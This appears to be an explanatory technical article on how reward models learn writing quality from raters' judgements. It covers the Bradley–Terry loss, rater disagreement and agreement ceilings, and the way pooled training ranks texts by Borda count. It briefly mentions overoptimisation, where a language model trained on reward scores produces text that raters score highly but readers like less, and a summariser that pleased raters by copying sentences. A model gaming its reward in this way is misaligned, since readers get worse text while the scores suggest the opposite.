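# Reward models trained on one person's or a few experts' judgements of writing, and what to do when raters disagree

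## How a reward model learns from raters' judgements

A reward model learns from people's judgements of texts to predict how much those people would like a new one, and gives its prediction as a score. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks where no rule separates right answers from wrong ones. Writing is one such task, because nobody has written down a definition of a good story that a program could apply. So developers ask people to compare texts, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the language model to write text that scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

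A reward model learns only from its raters, the people whose judgements its developers use as labels. The raters might be one person, a few professional writers or editors, or a large crowd. Where people disagree about writing, the reward model's scores will depend on who the developers asked. The writing model is the language model that the developers want to improve.

Reinforcement learning on a large language model can need millions of scored samples, more than anyone has the patience to rate, according to *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of an early experiment with poems and folk tunes. People can supply a few thousand comparisons, and a reward model that has learned to predict them can then score as many of the writing model's texts as training requires.

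### From a choice to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two texts written for the same request, with a label for the one a rater preferred. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Lambert asked two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhymed quatrains about a fish with a small bowl and a large heart. The other played on the fish's three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither poem is more correct than the other, so the label records only a preference.

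Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI asked raters for marks out of ten in an early version of their work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Two good raters often used the scale differently, and marks drifted over time as raters got used to the writing model's changing output. Asking raters to choose the better text avoids both problems, and most developers now train on such choices.

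The reward model usually starts out as a language model itself. Developers add a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a request and a text into one number, the score r. At first the number means nothing. Training adjusts the model until the differences between scores match the raters' choices, by way of a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

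P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 points gives 0.12. For each preference pair, training then tries to reduce a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(preferred text) − r(rejected text))

Suppose the reward model gives the rhymed goldfish poem 1.5 and the memory poem 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the rhymed poem is 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater prefers the memory poem, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other almost three times as hard. The same parameters produce the scores of all texts, so an adjustment for one pair also shifts the scores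 of similar texts, which is how the model can score a poem that no rater has seen.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 1.5 has meaning only relative to other scores. Because raters compare texts written for the same request, the training data do not establish whether a good limerick should score higher than a mediocre essay.

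### From a score to better writing

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, in which the writing model generates N texts for a request, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If four drafts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the reader gets the first. Best-of-N doesn't change the writing model, and each finished text requires generating N drafts.

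Reinforcement learning changes the writing model itself. The model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the word choices behind high-scoring texts more probable in future. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(text) − β × ln(probability of the text under the new model / its probability under the original model)

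The penalty grows as the writing model drifts away from its starting point. With β at 0.05, the value used in the main runs, a text whose probability has risen by a factor of e^20 loses one point from its score. The penalty is partly meant to keep the writing model close to the kind of text whose judgements the reward model was trained on. Outside that range the scores become unreliable, and training for a higher score can produce text that readers like less, which is known as overoptimisation.

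### The formula has no term for the rater

The Bradley–Terry formula contains two texts and their scores, but no term for the rater who chose between them. Developers train a pooled reward model on several raters' labels as if one person had given them all, so the model treats a disagreement between two raters exactly as it treats one rater's change of mind.

Suppose 100 raters compare the goldfish poems and 70 prefer the rhymed one. The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the rhymed poem ln(70/30), or about 0.85, points higher than the other. The gap would be the same whether 70 raters loved rhyme and 30 could not stand it, or all 100 found the poems nearly equal and leaned slightly towards rhyme. These situations are very different for a developer who wants to please particular readers.

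The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the absence of "annotator effects" in its list of what the formula assumes, and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Raj (2026) writes in *PEBS* that the model therefore fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual. Raters differ partly in how they use the rating scale, but Raj shows that correcting for this solves little of the problem. Adjusting the scores to the habits of each of 1,394 raters reduced the error in predicting their 0–100 ratings by 8.58%. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching a person's scale does not change which text they rate higher. The correction therefore misses differences in taste, which do change which text a person prefers.

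Some variants add a term for the rater. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one that multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each person. With a reliability of 1, a one-point lead still gives a probability of 0.73. With a reliability of 0.1, it gives 0.52, which is close to chance, so that person's labels have little effect on the scores. This works well if the raters share a standard and some are careless. But each text still has one score for all raters, so a careful rater with unusual taste can get the same low reliability as someone who clicks at random.

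*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, no finite set of pairwise choices, however large, can identify the mix of preferences behind them. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more texts. In *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, Lambert still lists it as an open question whether disagreement between raters is noise or signal.

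### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure of agreement is a percentage: the share of cases in which two raters make the same choice. It flatters the raters, since two people who toss coins over pairs of texts will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. With two equally likely options, 57% agreement gives a kappa of (0.57 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.14, which is low. If the raters pick the best of four texts, chance agreement falls to 25%, and the same 57% gives 0.43. Percentages from studies with different numbers of options are comparable only after this correction.

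### Who the raters were in the early work

Three OpenAI papers from 2019 to 2022 established the procedure. They are dated, but they show what kind of people supplied the judgements and how well the raters agreed with one another.

Ziegler and colleagues bought labels from Scale AI, a company that passes such work to freelancers. The raters read an excerpt from a book and picked the most "positive and happy" of four short continuations or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. Other raters picked the best of four summaries. Scale removed freelancers who did badly on test questions where several trusted raters had agreed. For the fiction tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases. These criteria are narrow, though, and a cheerful continuation is not necessarily well written.

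Training worked less well for summaries. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the raters liked that. The authors concluded that the raters had judged quality differently from how the authors intended, perhaps because looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues responded with much closer supervision. They decided what made a good summary and hired raters to apply that standard. New raters went through paid training on summaries that the researchers had already compared, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest performers. The many raters who produced the nearly 65,000 comparisons were therefore applying a standard set by a few people.

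Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They screened applicants for agreement with their own judgements and for sensitivity to harmful or delicate content. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. The requests ranged from stories to summaries to factual questions.

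The table gives the agreement that the papers published, with the kappa that follows if every option is equally likely by chance.

| Study and task | Options | Two hired raters | Researcher and hired rater | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful continuations | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
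| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, raters who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% (0.45) | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, raters who did not | 2 | 77.3% (0.55) | – | – |

In 2019 the hired raters agreed far less with the researchers than the researchers did with each other. A year later that gap had disappeared. Heavier training and selection may explain the change, but the texts and the form of the question had also changed. The researchers' agreement with each other was just under 0.5 (kappa) both times, on a task they had designed. Surprisingly, in the 2022 figures, raters who had skipped the screening test agreed with each other more than those who had passed it.

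None of the teams picked its raters for professional experience with writing. The later two also collected a single label for most comparisons, to save money or to cover more texts. Stiennon and colleagues found that, where they had enough labels, taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. With one label per pair, nobody can tell from the data which pairs the raters would have disagreed on.

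### What "captures writing quality" can mean

The claim that a reward model captures writing quality can mean three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim about a reward model is that it predicts the same rater's later choices. The rater's own consistency limits how accurate those predictions can be. If a person would reverse one choice in five on another day, no model can predict their choices perfectly, however well it has learned their taste.

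A stronger claim is that the model predicts the choices of qualified readers who contributed nothing to its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the people they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the others. The drop is small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about readers in general.

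The 73% agreement between raters is not enough to show whether the model's 72.4% accuracy was as good as it could be, because the highest possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two raters will agree 73% of the time, and the best possible predictor will also be right 73% of the time. If every pair instead divides readers 84 to 16, two raters will still agree 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right 84% of the time.

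Most people want training on a reward model to produce text that readers prefer. The reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to this, and Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy". Raj cites a measurement by Rezk and colleagues on a benchmark of personal preferences, where the ranking of reward models by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the ranking of the resulting language models. The direct test is to show readers the finished text, but the choice of readers matters here too. In the 2019 experiment, raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases, though the model was copying whole sentences 71% of the time. These raters came from the same company as those who had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows that the model has learned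 to please those raters but not whether its summaries should please anyone else.

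## How much readers and experts disagree about writing, and why

A rater may prefer the memory poem about the goldfish for reasons that most readers share, for reasons that mainly poets share, for reasons of their own, or for no reason that would still hold next week. The label is the same in all four cases. What a developer should do about disagreement depends on how much of it comes from each source, so it helps to write a judgement as a sum:

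judgement = shared quality + group taste + personal taste + rater error

Shared quality is what raters in general like about a text. Group taste is what one group of raters likes about it beyond that. Professional writers, for example, may be tired of tidy rhyme. Personal taste is what one rater likes consistently over time but other raters do not. Rater error is any judgement the same rater would not repeat on another day, such as one caused by a misreading or a click on the wrong button. A change of mind also counts as error here.

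Disagreement about writing is part error and part taste, and the question is how much of each. Researchers have often treated disagreement as all one or all the other. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) contrasts an "objective" model, in which labels are noisy estimates of a single answer, with a "subjective" one, in which every label is valid. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum between the two. It recommends removing disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions and recording disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience.

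### Separating the components

We can answer that question with correlations between ratings. If many raters score the same texts and the four components vary independently, each correlation measures a different part of the variation in the scores.

| Scores compared | What the correlation measures |
|---|---|
| Two raters from different groups | shared quality |
| Two raters from the same group | shared quality + group taste |
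| One rater on two occasions | shared quality + group taste + personal taste |

If the three correlations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, then shared quality accounts for 30% of the variation, group taste for 10%, personal taste for 30%, and rater error for the remaining 30%.

Dividing the last 60% into personal taste and inconsistency requires repeated judgements by the same rater. Raters with strong, steady and conflicting tastes can produce the same correlations with one another as careless raters who would agree if they paid attention, and recruiting more raters does not help distinguish the two. Cohen (2018) points out in *Estimating the intra-rater reliability of essay raters* that studies of essay marking usually infer a rater's consistency from the correlation with other raters. This counts all personal taste as error.

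### What essay marking has found

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen to see how people grade without a common standard. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five.

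That spread overstates the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a grade that each reader has a 1 in 20 chance of giving would appear on 93% of papers. The correlation between readers is a better measure, and its median was 0.31. If grades roughly follow a normal distribution, two readers with that correlation would agree on which of two random papers is better about 60% of the time (0.5 + arcsin(0.31)/π), compared with 50% by chance.

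The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about merit and five "schools of thought" that differed systematically. The rest of the variation in grades, more than half, was random error or the preferences of individual readers, which the analysis did not separate.

Readers' professions seem to have mattered little. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, which would be odd if lawyers or scientists had strong tastes of their own. The English teachers may have graded more consistently, which would make their grades correlate better with everyone's. The evidence that readers share a standard is also stronger than the evidence that they fall into groups with different tastes. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English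 Essay Readers*, had already found a large general factor among 20 readers of 38 essays, plus three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance.

Modern figures look better when they combine many judgements. The assessment company No More Marking uses comparative judgement, in which teachers choose the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale, much as a reward model's training does. Its paper *How reliably can we judge writing?* reports that pupils' scores at age 6 to 7 correlate at 0.76 with their scores a year later. Between ages 9 to 10 and 10 to 11, the correlation is 0.63. These correlations show that teachers' combined choices produce a stable measure, but they don't measure agreement between two teachers, because each score combines many comparisons and the pupils change over the year. The company says the correlation falls because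 more factors enter the decision as writing becomes more sophisticated. Teachers also take longer to judge older pupils' work. If this explanation is right, adult literary writing should produce even less consensus.

Ratings of literary texts fit that expectation. *CLIN* (2026) had five annotators rate short Persian texts on six criteria, including originality, emotion and overall creativity. Their average ratings had a reliability of 0.40 to 0.56, which corresponds to only 0.12 to 0.20 for a single annotator.

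A high agreement score can hide disagreement about which work is better. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria and their peer reviews on 24. Their agreement was 0.787 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but the correlation between their marks was only 0.27. This can happen when most students get similar marks, because two instructors' marks will then be close even if they hardly agree on which students are better.

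In *Assessing Writing Constructs*, Ross and LeGrand (2017) studied 1,315 undergraduate portfolios at the University of Pennsylvania, each scored by the student's instructor and an outside reader using the same rubric. The two scores were identical or adjacent in more than 90% of cases but identical in less than 70%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was very low. Ross and LeGrand suspect that kappa is partly to blame, since it can fall sharply when nearly all scores are the same. That explanation may be fair to the readers, whose job was to give students feedback. But a rater judging a preference pair has to choose the better of two texts, and agreement that most of the work is acceptable does not help with that choice.

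### Judging the same text twice

Few studies have asked raters to judge the same writing twice. The largest of those considered here is *An Investigation into the Self-Consistency of Raters*, in which 94 raters in Pakistan marked 25 examination essays twice, a few weeks apart, without a rubric. Most were highly self-consistent by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. Alpha somewhat overstates how closely the two markings agree, because it measures the reliability of the two combined. A correlation of 0.67 between them, for example, gives an alpha of 0.80. Still, correlations of that size are about double the 0.31 between different readers in 1961. The two studies used different essays and raters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement about essays comes from differences in taste.

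Experts can also change their scores considerably over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score a set of business proposals again after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The experts were judging matters such as technical validity and market size, so this is not evidence about prose style. The sample may also have been tiny, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth. A changed score also need not mean a changed preference, because an expert who became more generous could raise every score by a point and still rank the proposals in the same order.

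The same person can also be consistent about one aspect of a text and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, for example "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme. Many of the changes were small, with the same role beginning one step earlier or later, but kappa counts these as full disagreements. The study covers one reader's interpretations rather than judgements of quality, but it is a reason not to assume that expertise makes a reading repeatable.

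People repeat simpler judgements more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. They reproduced 16 to 19 of 24 ratings exactly, depending on the kind of similarity.

The available example of raters compared both with one another and with themselves is about pictures. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated ambiguous images of events, and five of them rated 60 images each again five months later. Annotators' ratings correlated at 0.673 with one another's and at 0.788 with their own earlier ratings. By the arithmetic above, about 67% of the variation was common to the annotators, 12% was personal but stable, and 21% was error. A model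 of the individual annotator could therefore learn roughly a third of the disagreement. Taste presumably plays a larger part in judging stories than in judging what a photograph shows, but these data do not measure how much larger.

### Whether experts share a taste

If expertise creates a group taste, a reward model trained on experts' judgements will learn different preferences from one trained on a crowd's. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI-generated stories while others find the opposite. They combined five public datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, the spread of topics and swings in emotional tone.

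Marco and colleagues then trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts the reader had rated higher, based on the differences in the texts' features. They recorded how heavily each model relied on each feature and sorted the 101 resulting profiles into two clusters. One contained mostly lay readers, whose models relied on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other contained mostly experts, whose models relied more on thematic variety, rhetorical devices and emotional dynamics. They concluded that the two kinds of reader have different priorities, and that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

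The trouble is that the experts and lay readers had read different texts.

| Dataset | Texts | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| SLM | film synopses of about 80 words | 68 business students |
| HANNA | stories from short prompts | crowd workers |
| Confederacy | stories of 250–1,200 words, all from one prompt | 10 creative writing students |
| Pron vs Prompt | film synopses of about 600 words | 6 literary experts |
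| TTCW | stories of 1,000–2,400 words | professional writers, critics and teachers |

A model of a reader's preferences can rely only on features that vary among the texts that the reader saw. Pron vs Prompt compares synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by the language model GPT-4, and the two sets barely overlap in their features. On the sentiment measure, Pron's average is 0.05 and GPT-4's is 0.78. Anyone who preferred Pron's synopses, for whatever reason, could therefore get a profile in which sentiment matters, and lay readers might have got the same profile from the same texts. The studies also used different kinds of human text. SLM used synopses from public film databases and TTCW used stories from *The New Yorker*, so it is unsurprising that readers preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons in SLM and 2% in TTCW.

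All ten students in the Confederacy data read stories about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Their profiles fell into both clusters, which is some evidence that the dataset alone doesn't determine the profile. But each student rated only 13 stories, so chance could easily have put them in different clusters.

A better test is to show both groups the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did this with 28 readers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The readers compared pairs of excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a person and one by an AI model. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair in which the AI model had worked from a prompt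 alone. The results imply that the experts chose the AI excerpt as better written about a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. The experts also agreed with one another more (kappa 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08).

So group taste is real, at least for these readers and texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) shows a similar split. Experts preferred the human text to prompted AI text in 82.7% of cases, and lay judges did so in 44.0%. The experts often praised or criticised the same trait in a passage. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Long sentences are a hallmark of Wallace's style, so another reader could consider them a success.

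The difference in kappa is harder to interpret. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but attention may also have differed. The experts earned $75 for ten judgements of quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Only repeated judgements could distinguish these explanations. The experts had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own, and they may have favoured the kind of prose their programmes teach. The two groups sometimes agree. Both preferred the AI model's excerpts after the researchers fine-tuned it on each author's books, the experts 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

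Experts also differ from one another. Lin and colleagues tried to predict the scores that nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, gave to proposals. Before any adaptation, a language model matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of different evaluation styles. This evidence is indirect because it compares each expert with a model rather than with the other experts, and some of the difference may come from how generously people use the scale. After the model was adapted with a few of an expert's scores, its accuracy still depended heavily on the criterion. It averaged 36% for technical validity, for which the proposal contains evidence, and 4% for innovativeness, which requires outside knowledge and a view of what counts as new.

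### Agreement depends on the pair

How often raters agree depends on the texts as well as the raters. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' work at OpenAI. In one pair, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, and the 22 votes split evenly. In another, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 votes went to a clear summary over a garbled one. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest type of comparison, between two samples from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a weaker model's summary and a human-written one.

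The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. If two texts have equal scores, two raters agree half the time. If the gap is 1 point, each rater has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring text, so they agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Agreement rises to 79% with a gap of 2 points and 91% with a gap of 3. A study that compares good stories with bad ones will therefore find more agreement than one that compares good stories with each other, even if the raters in both are equally skilled.

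When two texts are closer in shared quality, the other components decide more of the choices. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes of disagreement over chatbot answers and attributes many disagreements to style, such as how to organise an answer, where the choice often depends on personal taste. Some close choices are also hard to make. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth at least twice between two responses disagreed with each other more often, which the authors interpret as a sign of indecision. Raters who re-read the text agreed more often.

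This matters for training because a writing model's drafts tend to be closer in quality to one another than to the work of a much weaker writer. We should expect raters to disagree most on preference pairs made from such drafts.

### The highest accuracy a pooled model can reach

Disagreement limits how well any pooled reward model can predict raters' choices, however much data it learns from. How often two raters agree determines this limit.

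Take one pair of texts, and let p be the share of raters in a population who prefer the first text. Let m be the distance between p and one half. Two raters drawn at random agree if both choose the first text or both choose the second:

agreement on the pair = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2m²

A pooled model gives the same prediction for every rater, so it does best by predicting the majority's choice. It is then right with probability 0.5 + m. Now average over all pairs. If A is the overall rate of agreement, then

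mean of m² = (A − 0.5) / 2

The mean of a set of numbers cannot exceed the square root of the mean of their squares. Therefore

best possible accuracy = 0.5 + mean of m ≤ 0.5 + √((A − 0.5) / 2)

| Agreement between two random raters | Kappa, if chance is 50% | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.14 | 69% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 77% |
| 71.4% | 0.43 | 83% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% |

The first row matches the kappa in LiteraryTaste, a dataset of individual readers' choices between pieces of creative writing.

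As in the earlier example of 73% agreement, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere from the agreement rate, A, up to the ceiling, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Real data will usually fall between these extremes. For the 1961 readers, 60% agreement gives a ceiling of 72%, and the best possible accuracy is 69% under the same normal distribution that produced the 60%.

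A model can predict a rater's choices more often than raters agree with each other, though the agreement rate is commonly mistaken for the ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and they agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Since its own model reached 65.7%, it concludes that the model had closed most of the gap and that most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous pairs. But the formula puts the ceiling at 83%, so the model may have had 17 points left to gain instead of 6. That ceiling is for predicting one rater's choice, and a model could match the majority vote of three raters more often.

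The derivation assumes raters are drawn independently from one population. If raters confer before choosing, their agreement will overstate how predictable an independent rater is. Agreement within one population is also no evidence about another. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the general readers' kappa of 0.08 implies agreement of about 55% and a ceiling of roughly 65%. The experts' kappa of 0.41 implies agreement of at least 70% and a ceiling of at least 82%, but only for predicting similar experts.

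A model that is given the rater's identity can exceed the pooled ceiling because it can learn that rater's personal taste. The same formula gives its ceiling, with the rater's self-agreement in place of A, provided that the rater's errors on the two occasions are independent. A reader who repeats 80% of their choices has a personal ceiling of 89%. If that reader belongs to a population with 57% agreement, a pooled model could predict a typical member's choices at most 69% of the time, so a single-rater model could in principle gain at least 20 points. If the reader repeats only 60% of their choices, the personal ceiling is 72%, and there may be little personal taste to learn.

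## What is gained and lost by averaging many readers' labels

Averaging readers' labels, as a pooled reward model does, removes whatever one reader does not share with the others. It filters out misreadings and wrong clicks, which makes the average better evidence about a text than a single label, but it also discards a reader's lasting preferences, such as a dislike of second-person narration.

### How quickly errors cancel

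Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' judgements of the same texts. This is also the reliability of a single rater as a measure of what the raters have in common. Averaging k raters leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of everything else by k, so the reliability of the average is

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910.

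| Raters averaged | Reliability if ρ = 0.14 | Reliability if ρ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The average of three raters who each have a reliability of 0.40 is about as reliable as the average of twelve who each have 0.14. If a developer wants only a stable average, it is therefore worth paying up to four times as much for each of the more reliable raters.

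A reward model benefits from averaging even if each pair has only one label, because the same parameters score all texts and errors on similar pairs push the scores in opposite directions. Suppose 90% of readers would choose one of two texts if they paid attention, but 20% of raters click the wrong button. That text then wins 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). It still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.

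Averaging cancels out raters' errors only if the errors are independent. If most raters favour the longer text because it looks like more work went into it, adding raters measures that habit more precisely without removing it.

A reliable average can also be the wrong target. By this formula, the average grade of the 53 readers in the 1961 study would have a reliability of about 0.96, even though more than half of the variation in their grades came from error and individual preference.

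Two reliable averages can even disagree about which text is better. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts usually preferred the human excerpt to prompted AI text, while general readers more often preferred the AI text. If we use kappa as a rough value of ρ, the average of the three experts who judged each pair has a reliability of 0.68, and the average of the 19 general readers has a reliability of 0.62. More raters of both kinds would have made each average more stable but would not have brought the two closer together.

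### How a compromise can win

Suppose three stories answer the same request. A is spare and ironic, B is lush and romantic, and C is a competent story somewhere in between. Readers fall into three groups:

| Share of readers | Ranking | Enjoyment of A | Enjoyment of B | Enjoyment of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A, then C, then B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 45% | B, then C, then A | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | C, then A and B equally | 0 | 0 | 1 |
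| Average | | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

C beats A by 55% to 45%, because everyone whose favourite is B also prefers C to A. It beats B by the same margin. A reward model trained on these choices would score C 0.2 points above the other two, and best-of-N would then pick C every time. But 90% of readers would prefer another story, and readers enjoy C less on average than either A or B.

The labels don't show that anything is wrong. With C 0.2 points ahead and the others tied, the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces all three percentages exactly. Collecting more labels would not help either. If the readers who rank C second enjoyed it at 0.6 instead of 0.3, its average would be 0.64 and it would be the best choice by that standard, but every reader would still make the same choices and the training data would be identical.

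The forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports results from a *New York Times* quiz that paired passages by famous writers with versions by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Readers split 50–50 over a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and 51–49 over one from Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*. A reward model trained on the pooled labels for the McCarthy pair would give both versions the same score, whether readers were indifferent or sharply divided.

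### Pooled training counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result that explains why C wins. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's interpretation of the instructions is another. When raters differ in such unrecorded ways, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks texts by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule:

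Borda count of a text = average probability that a reader prefers it to another text in the pool

This is because raising a text's score reduces the loss whenever the model predicts fewer total wins for it against its rivals than it actually had. Training therefore stops changing the scores only when predicted and actual wins match, and a text with more wins must end up with a higher score. In the example, C wins 55% of its comparisons on average, and A and B each win 47.5%.

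The proof assumes unlimited labels, a model that can give any text any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random from the pool. Real training data only approximate these conditions. The last assumption matters because a Borda count depends on which other texts are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds a fourth story, a copy of A with a clumsy last line, and every reader ranks it just below A. A wins all its comparisons with the copy, which raises its average to 65%. C beats the copy only 55% of the time, so its average stays at 55%. A now ranks first, although no reader has changed their mind about A, B or C.

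Lambert connects reward models to a 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while satisfying a few conditions that each seem reasonable. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third. The Borda count violates it, as the example of the clumsy copy shows.

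Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks texts by average enjoyment if readers' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every text (the proof excludes some unusual distributions). Roughly, this means that every text divides readers to the same degree. That seems unlikely for fiction, where an experimental story can divide readers much more than a conventional one.

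They also simulated a case in which some options divided people more than others. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the people valued an option of 0.8 or above at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero, so the average value of every option still equalled its number. But an option at 0.9 had the same Borda count as one at 0.4, because half of the people ranked it near the top and half ranked it at the bottom. Standard training produced scores that closely matched the Borda count and not the average value.

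Pooled training does not always favour bland text. The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, so it can hide strong dislike as well as strong enthusiasm. If 55% of readers slightly prefer a gory ending and 45% find it unbearable, pooled labels will favour the gore. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. They acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences determine the result.

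### A reward model of crowd taste in fiction

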